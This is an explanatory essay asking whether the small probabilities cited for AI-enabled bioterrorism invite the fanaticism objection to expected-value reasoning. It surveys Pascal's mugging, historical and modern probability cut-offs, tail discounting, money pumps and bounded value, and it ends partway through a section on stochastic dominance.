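# Are the claimed probabilities of AI-enabled bioterrorism too small for expected-value reasoning?

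## What the fanaticism objection says and which probabilities it concerns

AI-enabled bioterrorism is an attack using a disease-causing agent that an AI system helped the attackers make or release. Forecasters and researchers publish estimates of how likely such an attack is and how many people it would kill. Advocates of precautions often multiply the two figures to argue that even an unlikely attack deserves a great deal of money and attention. Philosophers have long worried that when the probability is tiny and the imagined loss is enormous, the product can outweigh every ordinary concern, and a person who acts on it can look like a fanatic. Whether that worry applies to biological attacks depends on how small the probabilities are and on which probability is meant.

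### Expected value and very large stakes

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a health ministry can fund one of two programmes. Programme A will certainly save 10 lives. Programme B has a 1% chance of saving 2,000 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If each life saved counts as one unit of value, A has an expected value of 10 and B has an expected value of 0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 20. Someone who maximises expected value picks B, despite its 99% chance of saving nobody. That choice is understandable, particularly for a ministry that makes many such decisions and can expect its successes and failures to average out.

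But B's probability can be made ever smaller without lowering its expected value, as long as its payoff grows to match. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a 10⁻²⁰ chance (one in a hundred billion billion) of a payoff of 10⁴⁰. Its expected value is 10²⁰, the same as a certain payoff of 10²⁰. If the units are lives, the gamble's expected value is more than ten billion times that of a guaranteed rescue of all eight billion people now alive.

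Given a sure benefit v and a gamble that yields V with probability p, the gamble has the higher expected value whenever V is greater than v/p. If value has no upper limit, such a V always exists, however small p is. *In defense of fanaticism*, by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2020), points out that the result therefore depends on a theory of what is valuable as well as on the rule of maximising expected value. Totalism, for example, holds that the value of an outcome is the total of the value in all the lives it contains, so adding more good lives always improves the outcome. If value instead has a ceiling M, a gamble with a probability below v/M can never have a higher expected value than the sure benefit.

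Fanaticism, as Wilkinson defines it, is the claim that for any probability above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is some finite V large enough that V with that probability (and nothing otherwise) is better than v for certain. How large V must be can depend on both the probability and v, so fanaticism does not imply that a particular outcome, such as the survival of humanity, is valuable enough at a particular probability.

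Wilkinson's example concerns a gift of $2,000. One charity will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other funds speculative research into computing with an exotic form of matter, which has a minute chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. The research has the higher expected value, and would even if the malaria charity could save a billion people. Wilkinson concedes that this ranking is counterintuitive but goes on to defend it.

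The definition concerns gains, but the relevant version for bioterrorism concerns losses: for any tiny probability and any finite loss, there is some other loss so large that one should take the first loss for certain rather than face that probability of the second. The arithmetic is the same, but many people find this version easier to accept, since taking a sure loss to avert a disaster resembles buying insurance.

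### Being a fanatic and being mugged

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a robbery. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a multiple of its contents. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal reasonably replies that the larger the sum, the less likely it is that the mugger can pay it. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger waits for this answer before he offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 days for the loss of one, so Pascal, who maximises expected value, hands over the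 wallet.

Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is to commit himself to a single probability for every promise. If he had lowered the probability in proportion to the size of the promise, as he roughly did while they were talking about money, a bigger promise would not have helped the mugger. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a different solution that is also consistent with classical decision theory. The historical Pascal argued that one should believe in God because an eternal reward outweighs any finite cost. A standard objection is that there are many possible gods, some of whom might punish that belief. Hiller and Hasan make the analogous point about many possible muggers.

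Both escapes suggest that a person could be a fanatic in Wilkinson's sense without being vulnerable to Pascal's mugger. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* uses two cases to argue for separating fanaticism from that vulnerability. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will prevent a quadrillion deaths in an alternate dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and she promises to release it for the same pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the offers have equal expected value, but would still refuse the man's and accept the warlord's. Maximising expected value cannot explain these choices, and neither can a rule of ignoring small probabilities, because a cut-off high enough to exclude the mugger's offer may also exclude the warlord's.

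Kaczmarek explains it by how much of one's picture of the world would have to change if the offer turned out to be genuine. Snow in Los Angeles is rare but requires only kinds of weather that everyone already believes in, whereas a spell that works across dimensions would require abandoning the laws of nature as one understands them. Kaczmarek calls an outcome outlandish if it occurs only in models of the world that together receive a tiny share of one's credence, and proposes that a rational person may ignore outlandish outcomes while still weighing merely improbable ones. Ten heads in a row, with a probability of about 1 in 1,000, is improbable but not outlandish.

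Pathogens, laboratories and people who want to kill strangers all exist, so even a very low estimate of the chance of a biological attack is about the familiar world. The estimate can't be dismissed for relying on magic, but other reasons for dismissing it remain. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer in a pub. He appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to realistic, though infinitesimal, chances that an everyday action will affect the fate of humanity. His argument involves no magic, so if it is a mistake to buy him the pint on those grounds, the mistake has something to do with the numbers.

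### A tiny probability and a dominating stake

The fanaticism objection applies only when the probability is extremely small and the stake is so large that the expected loss is still huge. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of losing all eight billion people doesn't qualify. The expected loss is 8 × 10⁻¹¹ lives, less than a ten-billionth of one death, and nobody who maximises expected value would spend a cent to prevent it. A special rule for ignoring small probabilities would change nothing in this case, because the expected loss is already negligible. The objection applies if the stake is raised to 10⁴⁰ future lives, which makes the expected loss 10²⁰ lives.

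Ordinary safety work involves small probabilities without any such stake. According to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, jet engines fail about once every 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines nevertheless use aircraft that can land on the remaining engine, and they train pilots for a failure most will never see. The lives aboard and the millions of flights each year are enough to explain these precautions, so an objection that airlines take too many would be about costs and benefits.

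The opposite mistake is to infer from an enormous stake that the probability must be minute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who coined the name "Pascal's mugging", criticized this inference in a 2009 post, *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, another forum post, applies the point to human extinction. People who work in AI safety tend to give probabilities such as 10% or 20%, and even the post author's guess of 1% is about the share of people who have red hair.

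According to a reader's reply beneath that post, critics of arguments from the far future can accept that extinction is fairly likely but doubt that the future would otherwise contain septillions of people. On this view, the tiny probability is the chance of such a large future population. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction is 1% and that survival would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to 10²⁴ future lives. The expected loss among people now alive is 80 million, and the expected loss of future lives is 10⁻² × 10⁻¹² × 10²⁴, or ten billion. More than 99% of the total expected loss therefore comes from the one-in-a-trillion possibility, even though the probability of extinction is 1%.

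People often confuse the fanaticism objection with the complaint that nobody can tell a probability of 10⁻²⁰ from one of 10⁻²³. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* suggests that human reasoning already becomes unreliable at around one in a billion. That may well be true, but better evidence would solve that problem. The fanaticism objection would apply even with perfect evidence, because Wilkinson's donor could know the odds exactly and still feel that it was wrong to let someone die of malaria for such a small chance.

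### Which probability an estimate describes

The event probability is the chance that a catastrophe of a stated size happens in a stated period. Most published forecasts of biological risk are event probabilities.

AI may raise the probability of an attack by giving more people the skills to carry one out. According to the expert review summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, general-purpose AI systems can produce laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, but how much this increases real-world risk is still substantially uncertain because practical barriers to making biological weapons remain. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after they could not rule out, through testing, that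 the models would give novices meaningful help. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons, CNA reported.

The difference an action makes is the amount by which it changes the probability of the event, and this can be many orders of magnitude smaller than the probability itself. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an attack that kills a million people in the next decade, and a new safeguard would lower that to 1.9%. The probability of the event is 1 in 50, but the safeguard makes a difference of 1 in 1,000. An official whose work raises the chance of its adoption by one percentage point makes a difference of 1 in 100,000. On these invented figures, the official still saves ten lives in expectation, which is a lot for one career to achieve, and the calculation involves no astronomical stake.

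Critics usually direct the objection at the probability that an action will make a difference. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the case for strong longtermism (roughly, the view that effects on the far future matter most) gives the example of spending $1 billion on making advanced AI safe, for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the same money could help many people almost for certain. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, the spending saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Wilkinson cites an estimate that a malaria charity prevents a child's death for about $3,710. At that price, $1 billion would prevent some 270,000 deaths, if good uses for the money did not run out. The malaria charity therefore saves more lives if we count only people alive today. But AI safety does better if the catastrophe would also prevent more than about 19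 billion future people from existing, which is far fewer than 10⁴⁰. A 1-in-100,000 difference can therefore matter without stakes as large as the mugger's.

In the thread *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, Yudkowsky argues that reasoning is Pascalian only if the whole effort has a tiny chance of success, because any large effort that either succeeds or fails can be divided into contributions that each raise the probability of success only slightly. A critic in the thread answers that a donor must ask how likely it is that humanity survives with this donation and dies without it. That is the right probability to use in an expected-value calculation, but anyone who rejects every contribution because its effect on the probability is small will reject whole efforts, including ones that nearly everybody endorses.

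The length of time considered has a similar effect. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the risk of serious injury from crossing a road once without looking at about 8 in a million. Doing so every day for seventy years carries a risk of about 18%. A constant annual probability p becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over n years, so 0.1% a year is about 1% over a decade and 9.5% over a century. The chance of an AI-assisted attack is unlikely to stay constant while the technology changes, so these conversions are rough. Still, 0.1% a year and 9.5% a century can express the same belief, so it makes little sense to compare the size of two estimates until both cover the same period.

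Scenarios also differ in the number of deaths. In a limited-casualty scenario, an attack or epidemic kills thousands to millions of people and leaves civilisation standing. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity. If the threshold is 10%, that currently means more than about 800 million people. An extinction-level scenario kills everyone or leads more slowly to the end of humanity. The probability cannot increase as the threshold rises, since every event that kills 800 million people also kills a million.

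The stakes rise very unevenly. A toll of 800 million is 800 times a toll of one million, and the death of everyone alive is ten times larger again. Counting people who do not yet exist may multiply the loss by another ten or by 10³⁰, depending on what one assumes about the future. An advocate who is free to choose that assumption is much like the mugger who names his own reward. The same could be true of a global catastrophe, if one thinks it might end in extinction. Nobody can raise the stakes this way for an attack that kills a million people. Its expected toll is a million times its probability, so a critic who finds the resulting precautions excessive has to dispute the probability, the cost of the precautions or the value placed on a life.

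## Rules for ignoring small probabilities and where they draw the line

One way to turn the mugger down is to leave the least likely outcomes out of the expected-value calculation. Philosophers call this probability discounting. In the simplest version, which Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, calls naive discounting, a person chooses a cut-off and sets every probability below it to zero. The person then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks the option with the highest expected value.

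Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* describes a choice much like Wilkinson's, between a malaria charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives and a research project with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The project has an expected value of 10⁹ lives, a million times that of the charity. Someone who ignores probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰ would treat the project as certain to fail and choose the charity. They would do the same if the project could produce 10¹⁰⁰ lives, because they discard that outcome before considering its value.

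Three centuries ago, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring small probabilities to solve a puzzle he had invented, the St. Petersburg game. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player receives $2ⁿ if this takes n flips. The chance of that is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected value. There is no limit to the number of flips, so the expected value is infinite, yet the player has a three-in-four chance of winning $4 or less.

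With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, a player counts games of up to 13 flips (a probability of 1 in 8,192) and ignores longer ones, so the game is worth about $13. A cut-off of 1 in a million raises that to $19, and a cut-off of 1 in 2 quadrillion raises it only to $50. The choice of cut-off therefore has little effect on the value of this game, but it matters a great deal with a mugger, who can choose the reward after hearing the probability.

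### From a day's risk of death to 1 in 2 quadrillion

Nicolaus Bernoulli set a very high threshold. According to Neugebauer's *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (2010), he thought a player could ignore games of more than five tosses, which have a probability of 1 in 32. Neugebauer tested this by offering people versions of the game that stopped after different numbers of tosses. They would pay no more for a longer game once it allowed more than six tails in a row, and follow-up experiments suggested that they ignored anything less likely than about 1 in 16. People evidently ignore small probabilities when the prize is a few euros, but it would be odd to infer that they are justified in ignoring a 1-in-32 chance of dying.

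*Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010) is an English translation of the 1777 essay in which the French naturalist Buffon argued that any chance of 1 in 10,000 or less should count as zero. He based this threshold on the fear of death. Mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a 56-year-old man would survive the next 24 hours. Buffon argued that a healthy man of that age has no fear of dying that day, and that since no other hope or fear is as strong as the fear of death, he should disregard any other chance that small. He applied the rule to a lottery with one prize and ten thousand blanks. In his view, someone who buys a single ticket has no reason to hope, and if he insists on playing every day, one could bet him at even odds that he will die before he wins.

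Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, approved of Buffon's method but thought 1 in 10,000 was too high. He wrote to Buffon in 1762 that the mortality tables include people who are already ill and do fear death, so the threshold should be nearer 1 in 100,000. Buffon conceded that the odds for a healthy man might be slightly longer than 10,000 to 1, but thought a tenfold change unnecessary. The French mathematician Condorcet arrived at 1 in 144,768. Kosonen explains that this was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old man's, a difference Condorcet thought would worry nobody.

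All three figures depend on the assumption that people ought to ignore the risks they do ignore. The historian Edward Gibbon accepted Buffon's observation but rejected the inference. In *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, Gibbon attributes our calm to thoughtlessness, and asks whether we would still be calm if a public lottery were choosing someone to die at once and one of its ten thousand tickets carried our name. Buffon had considered a milder objection, that someone who accepts a friend's money for safekeeping writes a note about it the same day, as if sudden death were a real possibility. He answered that such a person is being honest to the owner and has no fear of dying. But the note protects the owner only because its writer might die, so the writer does seem to be taking the risk seriously.

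The mathematician Émile Borel set different limits for negligible probabilities at different scales. In *Probabilities and Life*, first published in French in 1943, he treated one in a million as negligible for an individual. That was roughly a Parisian's daily risk of dying in a traffic accident, and people would think a man mad if he stayed indoors to avoid it. Borel lowered the limit to 10⁻¹⁵ for humanity as a whole, because an unlikely accident could happen to any of about a billion times as many people, and to 10⁻⁵⁰ for the cosmos. On this reasoning, a government may have to attend to a risk that each of its citizens can ignore.

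More recent defenders appeal less to what people fear. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that every lottery in every decision has a threshold probability above zero, and that a rational person need not consider outcomes less likely than that. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, he reasons that everyone may ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero and no rule of conduct can demand infinite precision, so it must be acceptable to ignore outcomes whose probability is close enough to zero.

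Smith deliberately sets no single cut-off for all decisions. If he did, a person could ignore each of half a million independent one-in-a-million events, even though the chance that at least one of them happens is 39%. He also claims only that people may, not must, ignore small probabilities, so someone could still count them all and pay a fortune to play the St. Petersburg game.

Bradley Monton makes the stronger claim in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people should discount very small probabilities to zero whatever is at stake, because in cases such as the mugging, someone who maximises expected value will probably end up poor and near death for no good reason. Kosonen reports that Monton suggests a cut-off of 1 in 2 quadrillion but thinks it can reasonably differ from person to person. Bostrom's Pascal put the chance that the mugger would keep his promise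 at 10⁻¹⁶, a fifth of Monton's cut-off, so under Monton's rule he would treat the chance as zero and keep his wallet.

One can also give small probabilities less weight without ignoring them. The philosopher Lara Buchak discusses a rule that replaces each probability p with p², so that a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in a trillion. The mugger then has to offer a trillion times the contents of the wallet instead of a million times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Buchak needs a cut-off as well, because the mugger can make that offer.

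### One in a million

Regulators also use one in a million, but over different periods. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), sets its guideline for a broadly acceptable risk to an individual at a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rules for cleaning up hazardous waste sites generally accept an additional lifetime cancer risk of between one in 10,000 and one in a million, with one in a million as the starting point. Over seventy years, the British level adds up to about 70 in a million, seventy times the American starting point.

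Both bodies consider one person's risk from one hazard. If each of 70 million people runs a one-in-a-million risk of death every year, about 70 of them will die each year. A regulator who leaves such a hazard alone has judged that further precautions aren't worth requiring. That doesn't mean the regulator would ignore a one-in-a-million annual chance that all 70 million die together, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

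In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis proposes that nobody should raise the fanaticism objection to probabilities of one in a million or higher. He considers 10⁻¹⁰ reasonably Pascalian and 10⁻² definitely not. He calls one in a million a very conservative place to draw the line, because people routinely take precautions against risks that small and others consider this prudent.

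His first example is engine failure, which causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines have several layers of protection, so each layer lowers the risk only slightly, and a pilot who skipped a training session would probably cope if an engine did fail. Most people still admire pilots who practise diligently.

Voting involves a similar probability. Lewis cites an estimate that a voter's chance of deciding an election is k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the race is. With 20 million voters and k = 5, that is 1 in 4 million. If the better party would do $500 worth of good for each of 40 million residents, the total at stake is $20 billion and the vote has an expected value of $5,000. Someone who ignored every chance below one in a million would value the vote at nothing. The same rule would often make signing a petition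 or joining a protest worthless.

Lewis's last example is the search for asteroids on a collision course with Earth. He puts the chance of a "planet killer" impact at between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ per century, and lower still now that decades of searching have found no large asteroid on such a course. Most people are glad that somebody is looking. The chance is at most Lewis's threshold of one in a million, and probably lower, so if the example persuades us that the search is worthwhile, his threshold is indeed conservative.

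Lewis does not deny that probabilities as small as 10⁻⁶⁰ may need a special rule. He also accepts that people may overinsure themselves, that slightly laxer airline safety might be worth an extra disaster or two a year, and that asteroid researchers might do more good elsewhere. But in his view, any such errors would be ordinary cost-benefit mistakes that could be corrected without mentioning Pascal.

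*Some thoughts on fanaticism* raises a more direct difficulty using seatbelts, which philosophers have cited in a similar argument. The chance that a belt saves someone's life on a particular drive is tiny, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, and people may wear seatbelts out of a general commitment to reducing that larger risk. If so, we can infer little from the habit about how they would treat an isolated one-in-a-million chance. The same may be true of pilot training, which airlines adopt for millions of flights at once. Fastening a belt also takes almost no effort. Lewis's examples show that a probability of one in a million is no reason to dismiss a precaution unexamined, but not that people would accept a sacrifice of any size at those odds.

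The table below lists the proposed figures. Lewis's one in a million is not a cut-off, because he does not claim that people may ignore everything below it. The last column assumes that a risk of the stated size recurs independently for ten years.

| Proposed by | Figure | As a power of ten | What the figure concerns | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli | 1 in 32 | 3 × 10⁻² | One play of a game | Not applicable |
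| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Any hope or fear, based on one day's risk of death | About 1 in 3 |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ | The same | About 1 in 28 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | A difference in one day's risk of death | About 1 in 40 |
| US Environmental Protection Agency | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ | One person's additional cancer risk over a lifetime | 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 7 million |
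| Health and Safety Executive | 1 in 1 million | 10⁻⁶ | One person's risk of death per year | 1 in 100,000 |
| Borel, for an individual | 1 in 1 million | 10⁻⁶ | One day's risk of death | About 1 in 270 |
| Lewis, not Pascalian at or above | 1 in 1 million | 10⁻⁶ | Any reasonable period | Not fixed |
| Lewis, "reasonably pascalian" | 1 in 10 billion | 10⁻¹⁰ | No stated period | Not fixed |
| Borel, for humanity | 1 in 1 quadrillion | 10⁻¹⁵ | Any event on Earth | Not fixed |
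| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | A possible outcome of a choice | Not fixed |
| Nicholas Smith | No fixed number | – | Varies with the decision | – |

The choice of column makes a large difference. A critic who applies Buffon's number directly to a forecast for the next decade ignores chances below 1 in 10,000. But Buffon's reason for the number was that one may ignore a danger as small as a day's risk of death. By that reasoning, the critic could ignore a 1-in-10,000 risk every day, which adds up to almost a one-in-three chance over the decade.

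### Splitting a risk and adding it up

People can describe outcomes as finely as they like, and the finer the description, the smaller each probability becomes. A shuffled pack of 52 cards can be in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ different orders. If each order is a separate outcome, each one's probability is below every cut-off in the table, and a naive discounter has no probabilities left to rescale.

Suppose a town has a 1% chance of a flood next year. If an official treats each combination of date and 100 possible water levels as a separate outcome, there are 36,500 outcomes with an average probability of about 3 in 10 million. A rule that ignores probabilities below one in a million would let the official disregard nearly all of them and leave the town without a flood wall. Someone could split up a forecast of a biological attack in the same way. For this reason, Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson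 (2020) reject all such cut-offs in *Against the de minimis principle*. They argue that a cut-off either requires people to ignore things they plainly should not, even somebody's certain death, or is unusable by people with limited time and information.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, also objects that discounters ignore differences among the risks they exclude. With Buffon's cut-off, a 1-in-20,000 chance of death and a 1-in-20-million chance both count as zero, so someone following the rule would accept the thousandfold greater risk to save a penny. Some discounters use excluded outcomes to break ties, but that only helps when two options are otherwise equal, and these differ by a penny.

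Discounters can reply to the splitting problem by treating all outcomes of equal value as one. The date of a flood then makes no difference if the damage is the same. But damage varies too. Suppose the 1% chance of a flood is spread evenly over 100,000 possible amounts of damage, from $1,000 to $100 million in steps of $1,000. Each amount has a probability of 1 in 10 million, so the official can still ignore them all.

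Tail discounting is a more promising reply. The official ranks all outcomes from best to worst and ignores a small slice of probability at each end. If each slice is one in a million, the official drops the ten most expensive floods, which cause between $99.991 million and $100 million of damage, and a small part of the probability that no flood happens. Everything in between still counts, however finely anyone divides it. Kosonen considers this better than naive discounting because it also avoids treating a small chance of a prize as no better than no chance at all.

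Tail discounting doesn't specify the period over which to measure a risk. The 56-year-old who ignores a 1-in-10,190 risk of dying today has a 3.5% chance of dying within a year at that rate, which is a good reason to make a will. Lewis sees the same problem in his own proposal and suggests that a risk is not Pascalian if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up. This test is very permissive, because a constant risk of one in a billion per year reaches one in a million over a thousand years. The result therefore depends heavily on which ways of dividing up a risk count as reasonable.

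The post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests tying the cut-off to how often a person will face similar gambles. In the simplest version, a person may ignore a probability if it would produce less than one expected occurrence in a lifetime. On Lewis's figures, crossing a road daily without looking for seventy years would cause 0.2 expected injuries, so this rule would let a person stop looking. The post therefore considers a stricter limit, such as 0.001 expected occurrences. That lowers the cut-off to about 4 in 100 million per crossing, far below the actual risk, so looking both ways becomes sensible again. The post acknowledges that the stricter limit reflects how much a person minds the outcome, which the cut-off was meant to avoid considering.

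Small chances also add up across people. In one of Kosonen's cases, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration, which gives everyone a few seconds of excitement. If the crowd has 100,000 people and the bullet has a 50% chance of hitting one of them, each person's risk is 5 in a million. Buffon's cut-off implies that each of them should welcome the shot, even though it is as likely as not to injure somebody.

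In another case, an asteroid is about to hit Earth, and many operators each control a defence system with a tiny chance of stopping it. Kosonen gives no numbers, but suppose there are five million operators and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of success. If all of them fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. If each operator ignores probabilities below a cut-off slightly above one in a million, and firing has any downside, none of them fires and the asteroid hits.

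The operators could instead ask whether they have a good chance together. This rule saves Earth, but it makes what each of them should do depend on people they may never meet and can't affect. An operator should fire if five million others can too, but do nothing if theirs is the only defence system in the world, even though their own chance of success is the same in both cases. An operator who maximises expected value doesn't need this rule, because a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people is worth 8,000 lives in expectation.

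### Sharp lines and sure losses

With a cut-off of one in a million, a 1.01-in-a-million chance that everyone alive will die has an expected toll of about 8,080, while a 0.99-in-a-million chance counts as zero, even though no forecaster can tell the two probabilities apart. A discounter is also still fanatical about probabilities just above the cut-off. Kosonen points out that if Monton's discounter counts a 1-in-2-quadrillion chance, then for any sure finite good, the discounter would prefer a chance that small of some larger finite good. This assumes that value has no upper limit, and bounding value is a rival remedy. Raising the cut-off would stop this but would also exclude more of the risks that sensible people guard against. A vague cut-off makes the jump less abrupt but leaves people without clear guidance near the line.

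Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that the strength of the arbitrariness objection depends on where the small probability comes from. A gambler at a well-run casino trusts the model of the game that gives the ball a 1-in-38 chance of landing on 12. Doubt about whether a model is right is a different kind of uncertainty, like the doubt raised by Kaczmarek's shifty man when he promises to cast a spell in another dimension. Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* goes further and uses no probability value to identify which risks people may ignore. Either approach might justify ignoring the mugger, but neither gives a number to compare with a forecast.

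Discounters can also have inconsistent preferences over time. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in 10,000 and a discounter can choose between $1,000 in cash and a 1-in-1,000 chance of $10 million. The gamble's probability is above the cut-off and its expected value is $10,000, so the discounter prefers it. Now suppose the discounter must first win a 1-in-100 draw to receive either one. Before the draw, the gamble offers a 1-in-100,000 chance of $10 million, which the discounter treats as zero, while the cash option offers a 1-in-100 chance of $1,000, which is worth $10. The discounter therefore prefers the cash before the draw but switches to the gamble after winning the draw.

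A trader can exploit this reversal. The discounter starts with a ticket for the gamble and pays $1 to swap it for a ticket for the cash. If the ticket wins, the discounter pays another $1 to swap the $1,000 for the gamble. The discounter ends up with what the original ticket would have provided, less $1 if the ticket loses or $2 if it wins. Someone who maximises expected value would refuse the first trade, because the gamble ticket is worth $100 and the cash ticket $10.

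Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Kosonen regards money pumps as perhaps the hardest problem for every version of discounting, including tail discounting, because anyone can push a probability below the cut-off by placing another lottery in front of it. A discounter who sees the second trade coming can refuse the first. Another defence is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. The discounter buys the cash ticket and, if it wins, keeps the cash. This prevents the loss, but the discounter must turn down a gamble they now value at $9,000 more than the cash.

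Another weakness of tail discounting is that it can value the same reduction in a catastrophe's probability differently depending on how likely the catastrophe was to begin with. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which 10¹² future lives would be lost. One programme would lower that chance by one in a billion, and another would save 100 people for certain. A tail discounter with a one-in-a-million cut-off ignores only a small part of the 10%, so the reduction still counts in full. The tail discounter therefore chooses the first programme, which saves 1,000 lives in expectation. If the disaster had only a one-in-a-billion chance to begin with and the programme eliminated it, the same person would give the programme no value.

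Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, distinguishes small probabilities from small differences in probability, and argues that most practical decisions concern small differences. For example, a voter's candidate usually has a fair chance already, and one vote raises it slightly. Someone who intuitively rejects acting on a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the world will probably feel the same about lowering a 10% risk by one in a billion, but tail discounting accommodates only the first intuition. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise method of discounting either produces similarly fanatical verdicts or leads to circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

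Barrett defends the opponents of fanaticism by arguing that some objections work only against weaker versions of their view and that others also count against fanatics. Tarsney concludes, more modestly, that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive should hold that rationality requires neither the fanatic's choice nor the opposite one and allows a person to leave some of these options unranked.

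## Rules that limit huge stakes without a cut-off, and the defence of fanaticism

A person can turn the mugger down without using a probability cut-off. One way is to count every probability in full but limit how much any outcome can matter. Another is to compare how likely each option is to reach each level of value, rather than comparing the options' expected values.

### A ceiling on value

Suppose the badness of losing n lives is

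B(n) = (n × 10¹⁰) / (n + 10¹⁰)

When n is much smaller than ten billion, B(n) is almost equal to n. As n grows, B(n) approaches ten billion but never reaches it. Suppose one disaster kills a million people and another causes human extinction, with a loss of 10¹⁶ lives if we include future generations. The smaller disaster has a badness of 999,900, and extinction has a badness just under ten billion. Extinction is therefore about 10,000 times as bad, although it involves ten billion times as many lives.

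If extinction has a probability of 1%, someone who simply counts lives expects to lose 10¹⁴ of them. With the ceiling, the expected badness is at most 100 million, even if the future contained 10⁴⁰ lives. The 1% risk is then as bad as a sure loss of about 101 million lives. Buffon, Borel and Monton would all count a 1% chance in full because it is far above their cut-offs, but the ceiling still limits its influence.

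One defence of a ceiling is that each extra life adds less to the value of the world than the one before. Another comes from expected utility theory, in which people maximise expected "utility", which can be any increasing function of value, including one with a ceiling. Wilkinson mentions the economist Kenneth Arrow as a proponent of this approach. Neither defence determines how high the ceiling should be. If it were 10³⁰ instead of ten billion, a 1% chance of losing 10¹⁶ lives would again count almost in full.

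A ceiling also permits some choices that look fanatical. The function above measures losses from where we are now, but expected utility theorists usually apply the ceiling to the total value of the world. Tarsney, arguing against anti-fanaticism, points out that a benefit then counts for very little if the world is probably already close to the ceiling.

About 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose the same formula gives the value of a history containing n good lives, and humanity has a 99% chance of surviving long enough to bring the total to 10¹⁶. Adding 1,000 good lives for certain is then worth about 0.08 units, almost all of it from the 1% chance that humanity dies out soon. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth about 0.9 units. A person who adopted a ceiling on value to stop tiny chances from deciding their choices would therefore still choose the one-in-a-billion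 reduction over the 1,000 lives.

### Reaching every level of value

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes that a person may choose any option that no available alternative stochastically dominates, which is a much weaker requirement than maximising expected value. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both offer a 50% chance of at least $1, but only the second offers any chance of $2, so the second dominates the first.

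By itself, this rule permits some choices that most people would consider serious mistakes. For example, a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives does not dominate a 51% chance of saving ten, because the second option is slightly more likely to save anyone. The rule therefore permits a person to choose the second.

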